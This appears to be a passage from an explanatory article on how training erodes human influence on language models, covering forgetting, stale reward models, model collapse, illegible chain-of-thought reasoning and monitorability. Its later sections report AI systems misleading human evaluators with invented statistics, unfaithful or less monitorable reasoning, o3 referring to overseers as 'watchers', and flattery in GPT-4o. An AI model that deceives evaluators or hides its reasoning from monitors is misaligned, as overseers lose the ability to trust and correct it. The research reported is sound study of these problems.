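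Chen and colleagues also tried a lower learning rate, but in their runs it didn't reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more training. They tested it on answers the starting model had written, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Developers usually choose the settings that give the best result on the new task, which can weaken the model's other skills. When Joshi and colleagues chose settings this way for fine-tuning on chemistry, the model gained 2.2 points on chemistry but lost a further 7.1 points elsewhere, compared with settings chosen for both. They also compared fine-tuning with self-distillation, in which the model writes an answer and a copy of the model that has seen a demonstration supplies better probabilities for each token. Self-distillation still had an advantage in one of their three main tests. On questions from the American bar exam, it gained 26.7 points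 and lost 5.4 elsewhere, while fine-tuning gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. It also worked well across a wider range of learning rates. Training on a model's own text therefore seems to be more a protection against badly chosen settings than a requirement for keeping earlier skills. However, the direct comparison with reinforcement learning is narrow, and most of the new experiments use self-distillation instead.

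The link between distance and forgetting is also weaker than it first appeared. Across the small models Chen and colleagues examined, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, found that a model trained by reinforcement learning moved further from the starting model than a fine-tuned one but forgot less. It kept about 68 per cent of the internal components that the original model used for chemistry questions, compared with 52 per cent for the fine-tuned model. The researchers tested only one 3-billion-parameter model, and they applied reinforcement learning after fine-tuning, not instead of it. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports that more divergence often went with less forgetting on one of its two datasets,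 although each correlation is based on only six results.

The match between demonstrator and learner may also matter. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), demonstrations written by a Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in Google's Gemma than in another Qwen model. On a graduate-level science test that was not part of its training, the fine-tuned Qwen even beat the models trained by reinforcement learning.

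Joshi and colleagues found most of the forgetting in tests that require the model to write something, such as code, mathematics or a refusal of a harmful request. Multiple-choice scores held up better, which suggests that the model may retain knowledge it no longer uses properly in its answers. Average scores can understate forgetting. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) counts the questions that a model answered correctly before a training stage and wrongly afterwards. If a model scores 60 out of 100 both times, but loses ten correct answers and gains ten others, its average stays the same even though it has forgotten a sixth of what it knew.

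### Reward models that go out of date

In preference training, human judgement can also lose influence as the policy's outputs become less like the text that people judged, which is a main cause of overoptimisation.

Suppose people compare answers of 50 and 150 words and prefer the longer one 88 per cent of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap in reward is 2, so a simple reward model might learn to add 2 points for every extra 100 words. The policy then starts to write 400-word answers. If people's true preference peaks at 200 words, they might choose a 200-word answer over a 400-word one 98 per cent of the time. The reward model predicts a 98 per cent preference for the 400-word answer, even though every comparison in its data was sound and it fitted them perfectly.

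More comparisons of short answers wouldn't correct this error, but comparisons of 200-word and 400-word answers would reveal it at once. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes the general point that if a reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly, the best fit to old outputs differs from the best fit to new ones, and even unlimited data on the old outputs may not lead to the best policy. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) suggests that a model that takes two answers together and predicts which one people will prefer should depend less on where its training answers came from, though with limited data it would still depend on their source somewhat.

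*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) was one of the first papers to test the effect of collecting new human comparisons during training. Researchers at OpenAI trained two summarising models with 60,000 human labels each. For the first, people judged only summaries from the starting model. For the second, people judged summaries from the model as it changed throughout training, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times. Raters preferred the second model's summaries for 64 per cent of Reddit posts and 65 per cent of news articles. New labels made no real difference on two simpler tasks, continuing a story in a cheerful or a vivid style.

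The summarisation result is less certain than it looks. The researchers warn that training runs vary considerably and that they couldn't afford to repeat them with human labels. On the Reddit posts, raters preferred a model trained on 30,000 fresh labels to the one trained on 60,000, by 60 per cent to 40, so a gap of this size could be partly chance.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports a cleaner experiment on a model with 52 billion parameters. The reward models were less reliable at high scores, where they had few examples. Anthropic's researchers therefore had crowd workers compare answers from their best policy, added these comparisons to the old data, and trained a new reward model and a new policy. To check that the benefit didn't just come from having more data, they did two training runs with the same settings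 and about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only the original comparisons. The other used equal parts of the original comparisons, comparisons of answers selected by an earlier reward model, and comparisons of answers from newer policies. Crowd workers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

Each new round of labelling is also harder. The final reward model predicted people's choices 74 per cent of the time on the original comparisons but only 67 per cent on answers from the newest policies, because good answers are harder to tell apart. Reinforcement learning also makes a policy's answers more alike, so the researchers showed workers answers from several versions of the model at once to keep some variety in the data.

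New labels can't correct a reward model that keeps learning the wrong reasons for people's choices. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), researchers added new comparisons from the latest policy across 50 rounds. The reward model predicted preferences with very little error, but the policy trained on it still performed poorly.

### Training on text that models wrote

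Human influence can also fade through the training data, as models learn from text that earlier models wrote. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles and had it write a replacement dataset. They fine-tuned the next model on that dataset and repeated the process. In what they call model collapse, rare content disappeared first, and the text from later generations became repetitive and strange. By the ninth generation, a passage that began with medieval church towers had become a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

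Chance alone can start the process. Suppose a phrase appears in 1 per cent of texts, and each new model learns from 100 texts written by the previous one. The probability that none of the 100 contains the phrase is $0.99^{100}$, or 37 per cent. Once the phrase is gone, no later model can learn it from this data. After five rounds, it has disappeared in nearly three-quarters of cases, even if every model copies its training data's proportions perfectly. Real models also make errors, which the next model learns.

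The result depends on discarding the old data. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random tenth of the original text in every round, the damage was much smaller. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, added each model's text to all the text before it. Their language models remained stable, while models trained only on the latest text became steadily worse. If all the text were kept in the example above, the phrase could become as rare as one text in 600 after five rounds, but it could never vanish.

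They also worked out the errors exactly for linear regression, a simple method of fitting a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If the first model's error is $E$, the error after $n$ rounds is

$$E_{\text{replace}} = nE \qquad\qquad E_{\text{keep}} = E\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} < 1.65\,E$$

After five rounds, the error has grown by a factor of 5 when the data is replaced and 1.46 when it is kept. When all the data is kept, each new batch is a smaller share of the total, so its mistakes have less effect. The original data in the language-model experiments was a collection of children's stories written by OpenAI's models, so these runs show the value of keeping a fixed starting point, whether or not people wrote it.

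Two later papers are less reassuring. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) kept all the data but trained each model on a fixed-size sample, as a developer with a limited budget might. Performance declined slowly instead of collapsing. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025) showed in a theoretical setting that when even 1 per cent of the data is model-written, a larger dataset may not produce a better model. The findings are compatible because a model's error can stay within a limit and still be higher than it would have been with clean data.

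The 2026 experiment by Chen and colleagues shows that replacing the text in every round isn't always harmful either. Their model learned from a fresh set of its own answers each round and kept its other skills. But a program had first removed the wrong answers, and the training lasted only a few rounds.

### People who choose what models learn from

People can also do this filtering. Some image generators show users four pictures and let them pick one to enlarge. Users post their favourites online, and later models may be trained on those pictures. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, proved that repeated training on pictures chosen this way raises the average reward that the choices imply. If the developer adds no other data, the models eventually produce only outputs with the highest reward.

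Suppose a model writes two kinds of answer, A and B, equally often. It offers two drafts at a time, and people choose A over B 60 per cent of the time when they see one of each. The next model learns only from the chosen drafts. If $p$ is the share of A, the next share is

$$p' = p^2 + 2p(1-p)\times 0.6$$

The share of A rises from 50 per cent to 55 after one round, 74 after five, 89 after ten and 99 after twenty. A mild preference becomes nearly absolute, even though nobody wrote any text or set a low $\beta$. If half of the data in each round is the original human text, in which A and B are equally common, the share of A settles at about 55 per cent.

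Ferbach and colleagues also found that mixing in original data keeps the models close to that data while still letting people's choices have some effect. Their experiments used automatic scores in place of human selectors, so they confirm the mechanism but don't measure how strong it is online. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) examine a case in which a company pays users of a rival's service to make misleading choices, steering the rival's later models away from what its real users want.

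### Share of data and share of influence

The share of the data that people wrote depends on whether each round of training adds model-written text or replaces existing text with it. If each round adds as much model-written text as there was human text at the start, and nothing is removed, the human share after $k$ rounds is $1/(k+1)$. If each round replaces a random half of all the data with model-written text, the share is $1/2^k$.

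| Rounds | Adding to the data | Replacing half of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 (50%) | 1/2 (50%) |
| 2 | 1/3 (33%) | 1/4 (25%) |
| 5 | 1/6 (17%) | 1/32 (3%) |
| 10 | 1/11 (9%) | 1/1,024 (0.1%) |

These shares are a poor measure of influence. Suppose 40 per cent of the original human texts use "soft drink" and the rest use "soda", and every model reproduces the proportions in its training data. After five rounds of replacement, people wrote only 1/32 of the data, but about 40 per cent of it still uses "soft drink". If the original writers had used the phrase half the time, the final model would too, on average, so their counterfactual influence on this choice is undiminished. For a rare phrase, the same small share could matter a great deal, because the surviving human texts may be the only ones that still contain it.

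People can also influence a model without writing any of its training data, so counting only human-written text would miss this influence. In the example with two drafts, the selectors wrote nothing, but their choices raised the share of one kind of answer from 50 to 89 per cent in ten rounds.

The order of training also matters. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 10,000 Countdown puzzles, a negligible amount of text compared with its pretraining data. Nearly all the text the model had learned from still came from the web, but after fine-tuning, the model no longer won any comparisons in conversation.

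## Why outputs can become unreadable to people

A model can keep most of what it learned from human text and still write reasoning that nobody can follow. DeepSeek-R1-Zero did this when its reward covered little beyond the final answer. This matters to developers because they look for mistakes and misconduct in a model's chain of thought, the text it writes before its final answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* argues that reading the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a joint paper by researchers from competing AI companies and independent institutes, calls it a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety.

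### Four kinds of uninterpretable output

| Kind of output | Example | What a reader can't do | A suitable test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegible text | A chemistry solution that dissolves into unrelated words from several languages | Work out what the text means | Ask competent readers to restate it |
| Readable but unfaithful reasoning | A clear argument that played no part in producing the answer | Learn how the model reached its answer | Change the argument and see whether the answer changes |
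| Correct work too complex to check | A valid formal proof with a million lines | Review all of it, or grasp it as a whole | Have a program check every line |
| Intelligible shorthand | Notes without verbs or articles | Read it quickly | Ask readers to expand it into full sentences |

A model's reasoning can be readable and still mislead. Researchers asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 200 times whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no 198 times, explaining that the two are in different hemispheres. When they asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it wrongly answered no 126 times, saying that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Both arguments are easy to follow, but the second looks like a justification for an answer the model was likely to give anyway.

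Illegible text can be faithful, and shorthand can be both readable and faithful. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) quotes terse notes on a programming task that end "Many details. Hard.", which a programmer could read with little trouble. Treating every departure from good prose as a danger sign would raise many false alarms, and looking only for strange text would miss the fluent argument about the salt flat.

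When an AI system's work is correct but too complex for people to check, it matters whether something else can confirm the result. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell compares reasoning models to AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures. Nobody knows which statistical associations AlphaFold relies on, but they seem to work. Mitchell still wants models to be right for the right reasons, because many questions have no other way to confirm the answer.

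### The negotiators of 2017

In 2017 researchers at Facebook trained language models to bargain over a set of books, hats and balls. The models first learned from several thousand negotiations between people. They then negotiated with each other for a reward that depended only on which items each one obtained. When both models kept learning, their language drifted from ordinary English, and one well-known exchange consists largely of the phrase "to me" repeated.

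Repetition could carry information if both models had learned to interpret it. The number of repeats might stand for a number of balls, for example, but a transcript alone doesn't show whether it does. The researchers wanted agents that could negotiate with people, so they stopped updating one of the two models, which had been trained to imitate human negotiators. The other model could then earn its reward only by sending messages that this fixed model would respond to.

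A reasoning model uses the same parameters to write its chain of thought and to produce an answer from it, so training changes how the model writes the chain of thought and how it interprets it at the same time.

### The argument for drift

Many people expect reinforcement learning to make reasoning less readable, for the following reasons:

1. The reward scores only the result.
2. Many different texts lead to the same result.
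3. Nothing else ties the text to human usage.
4. The text will therefore drift away from human usage.

The first two premises have a simple mathematical form. Let $z$ be the reasoning, $a$ the answer and $r(a)$ the reward. Without a KL penalty, the average reward is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{z,a} \pi(z,a)\,r(a) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a)$$

The second expression does not depend on the reasoning. Two policies that give the same answers earn the same reward, even if one reasons in English and the other in strings of dots. Training on results therefore permits unreadable reasoning, but the formula gives no reason to expect it.

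R1-Zero's reward came close to scoring only the result, but most commercial models also learn from rewards for tone, length or language. A reward for readable answers can affect the reasoning too, because the same parameters produce both. Developers have also scored reasoning by accident. OpenAI disclosed that it had done so in some training runs and concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have substantially affected how well people could monitor the models. Redwood Research, an outside AI safety organisation, judged in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 per cent of the concern the mistake had added.

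**Many texts lead to the same result.** Quanta Magazine describes several experiments that support this. Researchers at New York University found in 2024 that meaningless strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text, and its performance on a formal task did not decline. In a 2025 study of open reasoning models, between 30 and 60 per cent of the steps had minimal causal effect on answers to mathematics questions. These results come from particular tasks, often with small models. On a long problem, a model probably has to write down some intermediate results, which rules out many texts, but it could still write them in any notation it can read back.

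Even without human feedback, the model's starting point helps keep its text close to human usage. Reinforcement learning starts from a model that has learned to write like people, and it can reinforce only text that the model already produces. Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning keeps a model closer to its starting point than ordinary fine-tuning does for the same accuracy.

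The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows how closely the penalty could tie a trained model's outputs to those of its starting model. Suppose the starting model makes 1,000 attempts at a question and 20 are unreadable. Half of the unreadable attempts and 40 per cent of the readable ones are correct, so 10 of the 402 correct attempts are unreadable. With a pass-or-fail reward, the formula scales the probability of every correct attempt by the same factor, so the unreadable share rises only from 2 to 2.5 per cent, even if training eliminates every wrong answer.

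Real training can change outputs further because it learns from a limited sample of attempts. It can reinforce an odd phrase by chance, and shared parameters then spread the change to other questions. DeepSeek also regularly replaced R1-Zero's reference model, which let small departures from each version add up.

A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee readable text. Suppose the starting model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of writing an odd word at each position, and the trained model has a 1 in 50 chance. The divergence is only about 0.04 nats per token, but a page of 500 tokens would contain about ten odd words. Shenfeld and colleagues measured divergence and forgetting, which don't show whether a person could still read the reasoning.

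When training ties a model's outputs only weakly to ordinary human language, the wording can drift, but the weak tie doesn't determine the direction. In the simplest model of copying, each round copies the proportions in a random sample of the previous round. If a wording has no effect on success, its chance of eventually taking over equals its starting share. So if 1,000 common expressions each have an odd variant with a 2 per cent share, about 20 of those variants will take over and the rest will die out. Chance alone would therefore produce mostly ordinary text with a few lasting oddities. The text could become much stranger if each odd word made another more likely, which is plausible because a model predicts every token from the text so far.

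A model's reasoning is therefore likely to drift somewhat when developers reward only results and do little to keep the model close to the starting model. How far reasoning has drifted, and whether the strange parts help the model reach its answers, are empirical questions.

### Fourteen models on the same questions

Jose tested 14 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult graduate-level science questions. Ten were reasoning models: R1, R1-Zero, Alibaba's QwQ and Qwen3 235B, and six of Anthropic's Claude models. The other four were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models trained on R1's outputs.

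He divided each chain of thought into chunks of about 5,000 characters and had a language model grade each chunk for illegibility. His examples from R1 all concern one question about a reaction of bromobenzene. Text that scored 1 consists of ordinary sentences, and text that scored 3 is condensed but clear. At 5, the name of the composer Sibelius appears in the middle of a chemical term. Above 5, the text becomes hard to monitor. A passage that scored 8 includes "Mom likes y'all base abstracts" and little recognisable chemistry, but it reaches an answer, 2.

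Every reasoning model except the Claude models sometimes wrote illegible reasoning, then returned to clear prose for its final answer. The reasoning usually started legible and got worse as it went on, and harder questions led to more illegible reasoning. Jose suggests that as a chain of thought gets longer, it can drift further from the kind of text the model trained on. The return to clear prose suggests that the models had not simply lost the ability to write coherently at length.

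DeepSeek-V3 almost never wrote illegible text. Since R1 and R1-Zero share its pretraining, Jose takes this as evidence that reinforcement learning caused their illegibility. The inference is reasonable, but the models differ in other ways too. The standard version of V3 had its own fine-tuning and preference training, and it writes much shorter reasoning, so there is less text over which legibility could gradually decline.

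R1's average illegibility score of 4.30 is harder to explain. It was nearly as high as R1-Zero's 4.59, even though DeepSeek had fine-tuned R1 on readable reasoning and rewarded it for keeping to one language. Either that training had little effect on these questions, or the scores reflect something else.

The paper's versions also differ on how model size affects legibility. Jose reports in his conference abstract that larger models tend to be less legible than smaller ones with the same kind of training, but in his later summary he describes illegibility as mostly uncorrelated with size. Both can be true if size affects legibility within a model family but legibility varies much more between families. The study covered only 14 models, six of them from one company, so neither pattern is well established.

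The Claude models show that strong performance doesn't require illegible reasoning, but not that reinforcement learning leaves reasoning legible by default. Jose notes that Claude models gained less than others from writing a chain of thought, which suggests that Anthropic may have used less reinforcement learning for extended reasoning. Anthropic also trained directly on the reasoning of some earlier models, and later models learned from text those models wrote, so the first premise of the drift argument may not have held for Claude.

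### Cutting out the illegible parts

To test whether illegible text helps a model, Jose cut each of QwQ's chains of thought at the point where chunks began to score 6 or more for illegibility. He then gave QwQ the part before the cut and asked for an answer immediately. Accuracy fell sharply, which suggests that some of the useful reasoning came after the cut.

The reported fall in accuracy differs between versions. Jose's summary gives a 36 per cent increase in incorrect answers, while the conference abstract gives a 53 per cent reduction in accuracy. Both figures would fit a fall from 68 to 32 per cent, which is 36 percentage points, or 53 per cent of the starting accuracy. If wrong answers instead rose by 36 per cent of their original number, QwQ's starting accuracy would have been about 40 per cent, well below its usual score on these questions. The figures could also come from different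 runs.

The fall in accuracy is limited evidence that the strange passages help the model because, as readers pointed out in the discussion of Jose's summary, cutting a chain of thought also removes any sensible reasoning after the cut. If a model works out half of a problem, writes 200 nonsense words and then works out the other half, cutting at the first nonsense word would lower accuracy even if the nonsense did nothing. Jose repeated the test with chunks of 500 characters and got similar results. This rules out large chunks having removed too much legible text around the cut, but the test still removed any legible reasoning further on.

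The test also puts the model in an unfamiliar situation, because its training didn't include answering halfway through a thought. Caleb Biddulph, who coined the term "vestigial reasoning" for text that no longer does anything useful, pointed to a comparable result with a model that handled loan applications. At his request, another researcher prompted that model to answer immediately, and its performance fell from 99.5 to 81.3 per cent. Biddulph thinks this happened simply because the situation was unfamiliar to the model.

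A better test would delete only the nonsensical words, fine-tune the model on the edited text until it adapted to the change, and then measure accuracy. One critic thought there was a 90 per cent chance that accuracy would fall by no more than 3 per cent. Jose expected a larger drop for the most illegible models, partly because even capable language models struggle to identify which words matter. He planned a similar experiment but never ran it.

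### What the correlation shows

Jose also had QwQ answer every question 100 times and compared legible and illegible attempts at the same question, which removes the effect of difficulty. The correlation between legibility and success was positive on some questions and negative on others, and averaged only 0.061. A correlation of that size accounts for less than 0.5% of the variation in success.

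If illegible text were a better way to think, attempts that used it should have succeeded more often. This result is therefore stronger evidence against a powerful private language than the cutting test is for one. But it doesn't prove that the text is useless, because the model may write illegibly mainly when it is stuck, which could hide a benefit.

Suppose that strange text raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points in every situation. Of 50 attempts that go smoothly, 10 contain strange text and succeed 80 per cent of the time, while the other 40 succeed 60 per cent of the time. Of 50 attempts that run into trouble, 40 contain strange text and succeed 50 per cent of the time, while the other 10 succeed 30 per cent of the time. Overall, attempts with strange text succeed 56 per cent of the time and the others 54 per cent. The gap shrinks to 2 points because strange text appears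 mostly in attempts that run into trouble, which succeed less often.

### Trouble with the measurements

*What counts as illegible reasoning?*, a follow-up post from April 2026, questioned the scores. Its author had hoped to extend Jose's work but had difficulty reproducing R1's illegible text, according to a comment on Jose's summary. Different grading models also gave inconsistent scores. Some seemed to penalise Chinese words even where these made sense in context, and so may have treated bilingual shorthand as gibberish. The author considers the scores useful for finding passages to examine, but perhaps too imprecise to show whether illegible text helps the model reason.

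In a different test, the same researcher gave QwQ entire chains of thought and measured how often it then answered correctly. Chains with higher illegibility scores led to more correct answers, but the effect disappeared after adjusting for length. Longer chains seem to have helped, and they also tended to be less legible.

R1's unreadable text may have come from the servers that ran it. Companies that host open models configure them differently, and some users have found that a badly configured server makes R1 lapse into random words. Jose, however, recalled that the servers producing legible text were running compressed versions of the model. He also found that a low sampling temperature reduced the problem. A general server fault should have damaged the final answers too, but Jose's models always returned to legible text. Final answers are much shorter, though, so an error has fewer chances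 to start and build up.

This dispute bears more on R1's scores than on the general claim. DeepSeek itself reported that R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, and nobody disputes that OpenAI's o3 wrote passages full of misplaced words such as "disclaim" and "vantage". It is still unclear how often R1 does anything similar when it runs properly.

### Trying to make small models illegible

In *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* (2026), researchers tried to produce illegible reasoning in two small models, of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, that had already learned to reason from R1's outputs. They trained the models with GRPO on mathematics problems, mostly at school level, and varied the sampling temperature, the KL penalty and the length limit. A language model rated the readability of the models' reasoning from 0 to 100.

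Sampling temperature controls how often a program picks unlikely tokens. At temperature $T$, a token with probability $p_i$ gets the new probability

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose a model gives 99.99 per cent of its probability to one sensible token and spreads the remaining 0.01 per cent evenly over 150,000 others. At a temperature of 1, it writes one of those other tokens once in 10,000 tokens on average. At 1.3, it does so about once in 80 tokens, and at 1.5 about once in ten.

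This fits what the experiment found. At a temperature of 1.5, with a small added reward for unpredictable text, several runs produced more and more nonsense while accuracy rose or stayed level. At 1.3, or without the added reward, the runs produced little or no nonsense. In a longer run on about 64,000 varied problems, a temperature of 1.5 led to nonsense even without the added reward. The model eventually wrote some nonsense even when the researchers sampled from it at a temperature of 1, so it had learned to write that way during training.

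The nonsense did not appear to contribute to the reasoning. In one example, the model must work out how many weeks of babysitting at $80 a week would pay for an $800 phone after a $240 trade-in. Fragments of code and characters from half a dozen writing systems interrupt the text, but between them the model subtracts 240 from 800, divides 560 by 80 and gets 7. A likely explanation is that the high temperature put nonsense into nearly every attempt, successful or not, and that training then favoured attempts in which the model ignored it.

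The researchers also reversed the KL penalty, so that the model earned reward for moving away from its starting point. They expected this to encourage unfamiliar ways of reasoning. Instead, the models often solved the problem in clear English and then added hundreds of punctuation marks or other meaningless tokens, which increased the divergence without risking a wrong answer.

Length limits did not produce a compressed language either. After training with a mixture of 10-token and 500-token budgets, the 7-billion-parameter model still used about 270 tokens on problems with a 10-token budget. It solved 86.5 per cent of them, against 88.8 per cent with the 500-token budget. When every problem had a budget of 50 tokens, the model learned over a long run to write exactly 50 tokens and guess. Asked by how many metres one runner beat another in a 200-metre race, it twice gave the answer as 14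 metres, without any calculation. The correct answer is 56. Gradually reducing the budget shortened responses to about 180 tokens and left the reasoning mostly legible, but accuracy fell from a peak of 80 per cent to 47 per cent.

The study covers only small models and uses an unrealistic temperature of 1.5. Its models' final answers were also damaged, while those of Jose's models stayed clear. Still, it shows that reinforcement learning can make text look alien while the actual reasoning remains visible, so strange text is weak evidence of a hidden language.

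### Competing explanations

Illegible reasoning has at least four possible explanations. The model may have learned a more efficient language. The strange text may be a by-product of credit assignment, the step in training that determines which tokens are reinforced. It may result from random drift. Or it may act as filler, which gives the model more computing steps or pushes an unsuccessful line of thought further back in the text.

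| Explanation | Accuracy if one deletes the strange text and retrains | Other evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient language | Falls | A faithful translation into English needs more tokens, and changing a strange word changes the answer in a consistent way |
| By-product of credit assignment | Stays the same | Strange text becomes rarer when each update averages over more attempts |
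| Random drift | Stays the same | Separate training runs settle on different oddities |
| Filler | Falls, but recovers if dots or other neutral text replace it | Strange text tends to follow a failed approach and precede a new one |

Besides the near-zero correlation and the failed length experiments, DeepSeek-V3.2 provides direct evidence that unreadable outputs are not a more efficient language. Its developers penalise long reasoning, and on logic puzzles about animals it shortens "Dog" to "Dg", although "Dog" takes one token and "Dg" takes two. One passage of this shorthand used 92 tokens and would have used 89 written out in full. V3.2 also occasionally inserts a Chinese phrase with a wrong character that sounds the same as the right one, a mistake people make when they type Chinese phonetically. Such shorthand probably comes from people's hasty notes in the pretraining text, since a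 new code would be unlikely to contain their typing errors.

Some words acquire special meanings. In o3's reasoning, "watchers" often refers to people who might be checking on the model. Jose points out that an overseer who had seen the word in other transcripts could recognise it in an otherwise baffling passage. This usage is closer to jargon than to a new language, but readers who don't know the jargon can still fail to understand the text.

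Some illegible text may be a by-product of how GRPO assigns credit. GRPO credits every token in an attempt equally, so a rare success strongly reinforces any stray word it contains. Over many questions these effects should cancel out, but they do so less reliably when successes are rare. This would help explain why harder questions lead to more illegible text.

Jose favours a version of this explanation. He cites an experiment in which training improved when researchers ignored the 80 per cent of tokens that were most predictable to the model. If most of the learning comes from a few pivotal words, strong training could reinforce those words and neglect the sentences around them. He thinks the strange words carry no content but still prompt the model's next step. Biddulph objects that truly vestigial text does nothing, and that removing it merely confuses a model that is used to it. Retraining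 without the strange words would show who is right.

**Random drift.** In the small-model experiments, runs with different random seeds often converged on the same tokens, including "Schedulers" and "Illuminate". Chance alone should have produced different oddities in different runs, so something in the starting model or the method must have made these tokens more likely. Drift could still explain words that became common in only one company's models.

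Some unreadable text may be filler, since the experiments with dots show that meaningless tokens can help in some circumstances. In one o3 transcript, the model repeats words in a long loop, writes that it will step back, and then deals with the question. The loop may have worked as a reset, or the model may just have happened to escape it. When someone asked o3 to interpret a string of words it often uses, it wrote the same 14-word phrase 14 times in a row, which is hard to see as an efficient use of computation.

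Several explanations may be true of the same model at different times. A word might appear by accident, spread because training happened to reinforce it, and later become useful as filler. Training for correct answers may also not be the only cause. In the few transcripts available from o3 before its safety training, odd words are already common, but long repetitive loops are much rarer than in the finished model. The evidence favours accidents of training over an efficient private language, but nobody has yet published the retraining experiment that would settle the question for large models.

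### Readable reasoning that reveals less

A model's reasoning can become less informative while remaining readable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) studied how pretraining, model design, reinforcement learning and model-written data affect how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning, and how far it can control what its reasoning looks like. Both properties are related to how well people can monitor the model.

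If a model can solve a problem without writing anything down, its written reasoning may leave out the steps that mattered. If it can change its reasoning on request, the text is a less reliable record of how it reached the answer. The chain of thought could be grammatical in both cases.

OpenAI found that models solved more problems without written reasoning when their base models were better at predicting text, as measured by lower perplexity. Some design changes had the same effect. Better pretraining may therefore make a model's reasoning less revealing, even though it teaches the model to predict human writing more accurately. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written data could increase control over the reasoning.

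The researchers predict that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable, but they base this forecast on two measures they call imperfect. A model that can solve a problem without writing may still write out its real reasoning, and one that can control its text may have no tendency to mislead. The change also may not be permanent. Bakker and Anwar (2026) report in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that further training made reasoning more informative again in three models where it had deteriorated.

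## Training for outputs that people can read and check

A person can follow every sentence of an answer and still misjudge whether it is right. An output is readable if a competent person can follow it, approved if a person accepts it, and checkable if people usually accept it when it is correct and reject it when it is wrong. Training can improve one of these properties while damaging another.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right. People approve 80 per cent of the right answers and 30 per cent of the wrong ones, which is 40 + 15 = 55 answers. After more training the model still gets 50 right, but its wrong answers are more persuasive and people approve half of them, so total approvals rise to 65. A developer who records only approval would report a gain of 10 points, although the model is no more accurate and people miss 10 more errors.

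### When training on approval hides mistakes

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in an experiment with real evaluators and two tasks that had known answers. In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the programming task, another model of the same size wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed every stored test for the problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

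The rewards substituted for human approval. For reading, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and the other on the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. For programming, they had too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so they watched how people checked programs. People typically wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest stored tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, almost as high as the correlation between two people's verdicts (0.63).

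Thirty-five experienced readers and ten students who knew Python then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. The readers had three minutes for each answer, while the students had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
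| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy barely improved. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the increase. The evaluators didn't become careless either, as programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. In each of the three set-ups, at least 71 per cent of evaluators made more errors after the model was trained, so the result doesn't come from a few gullible people.

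The trained reading model supported wrong answers with invented statistics and argued consistently for one side, whereas the earlier model sometimes switched sides partway through. The trained model's arguments were, if anything, easier to follow. The trained programming model's code was harder to follow, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on their own tests. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the stored tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3 per cent of the stored tests, but people could easily find its error. Approval rose in both tasks, whether the outputs became easier or harder to read.

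When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved and their mistakes misled people far less often. The problem came from rewarding something that only resembled correctness, much as training on users' ratings rewarded flattery in GPT-4o.

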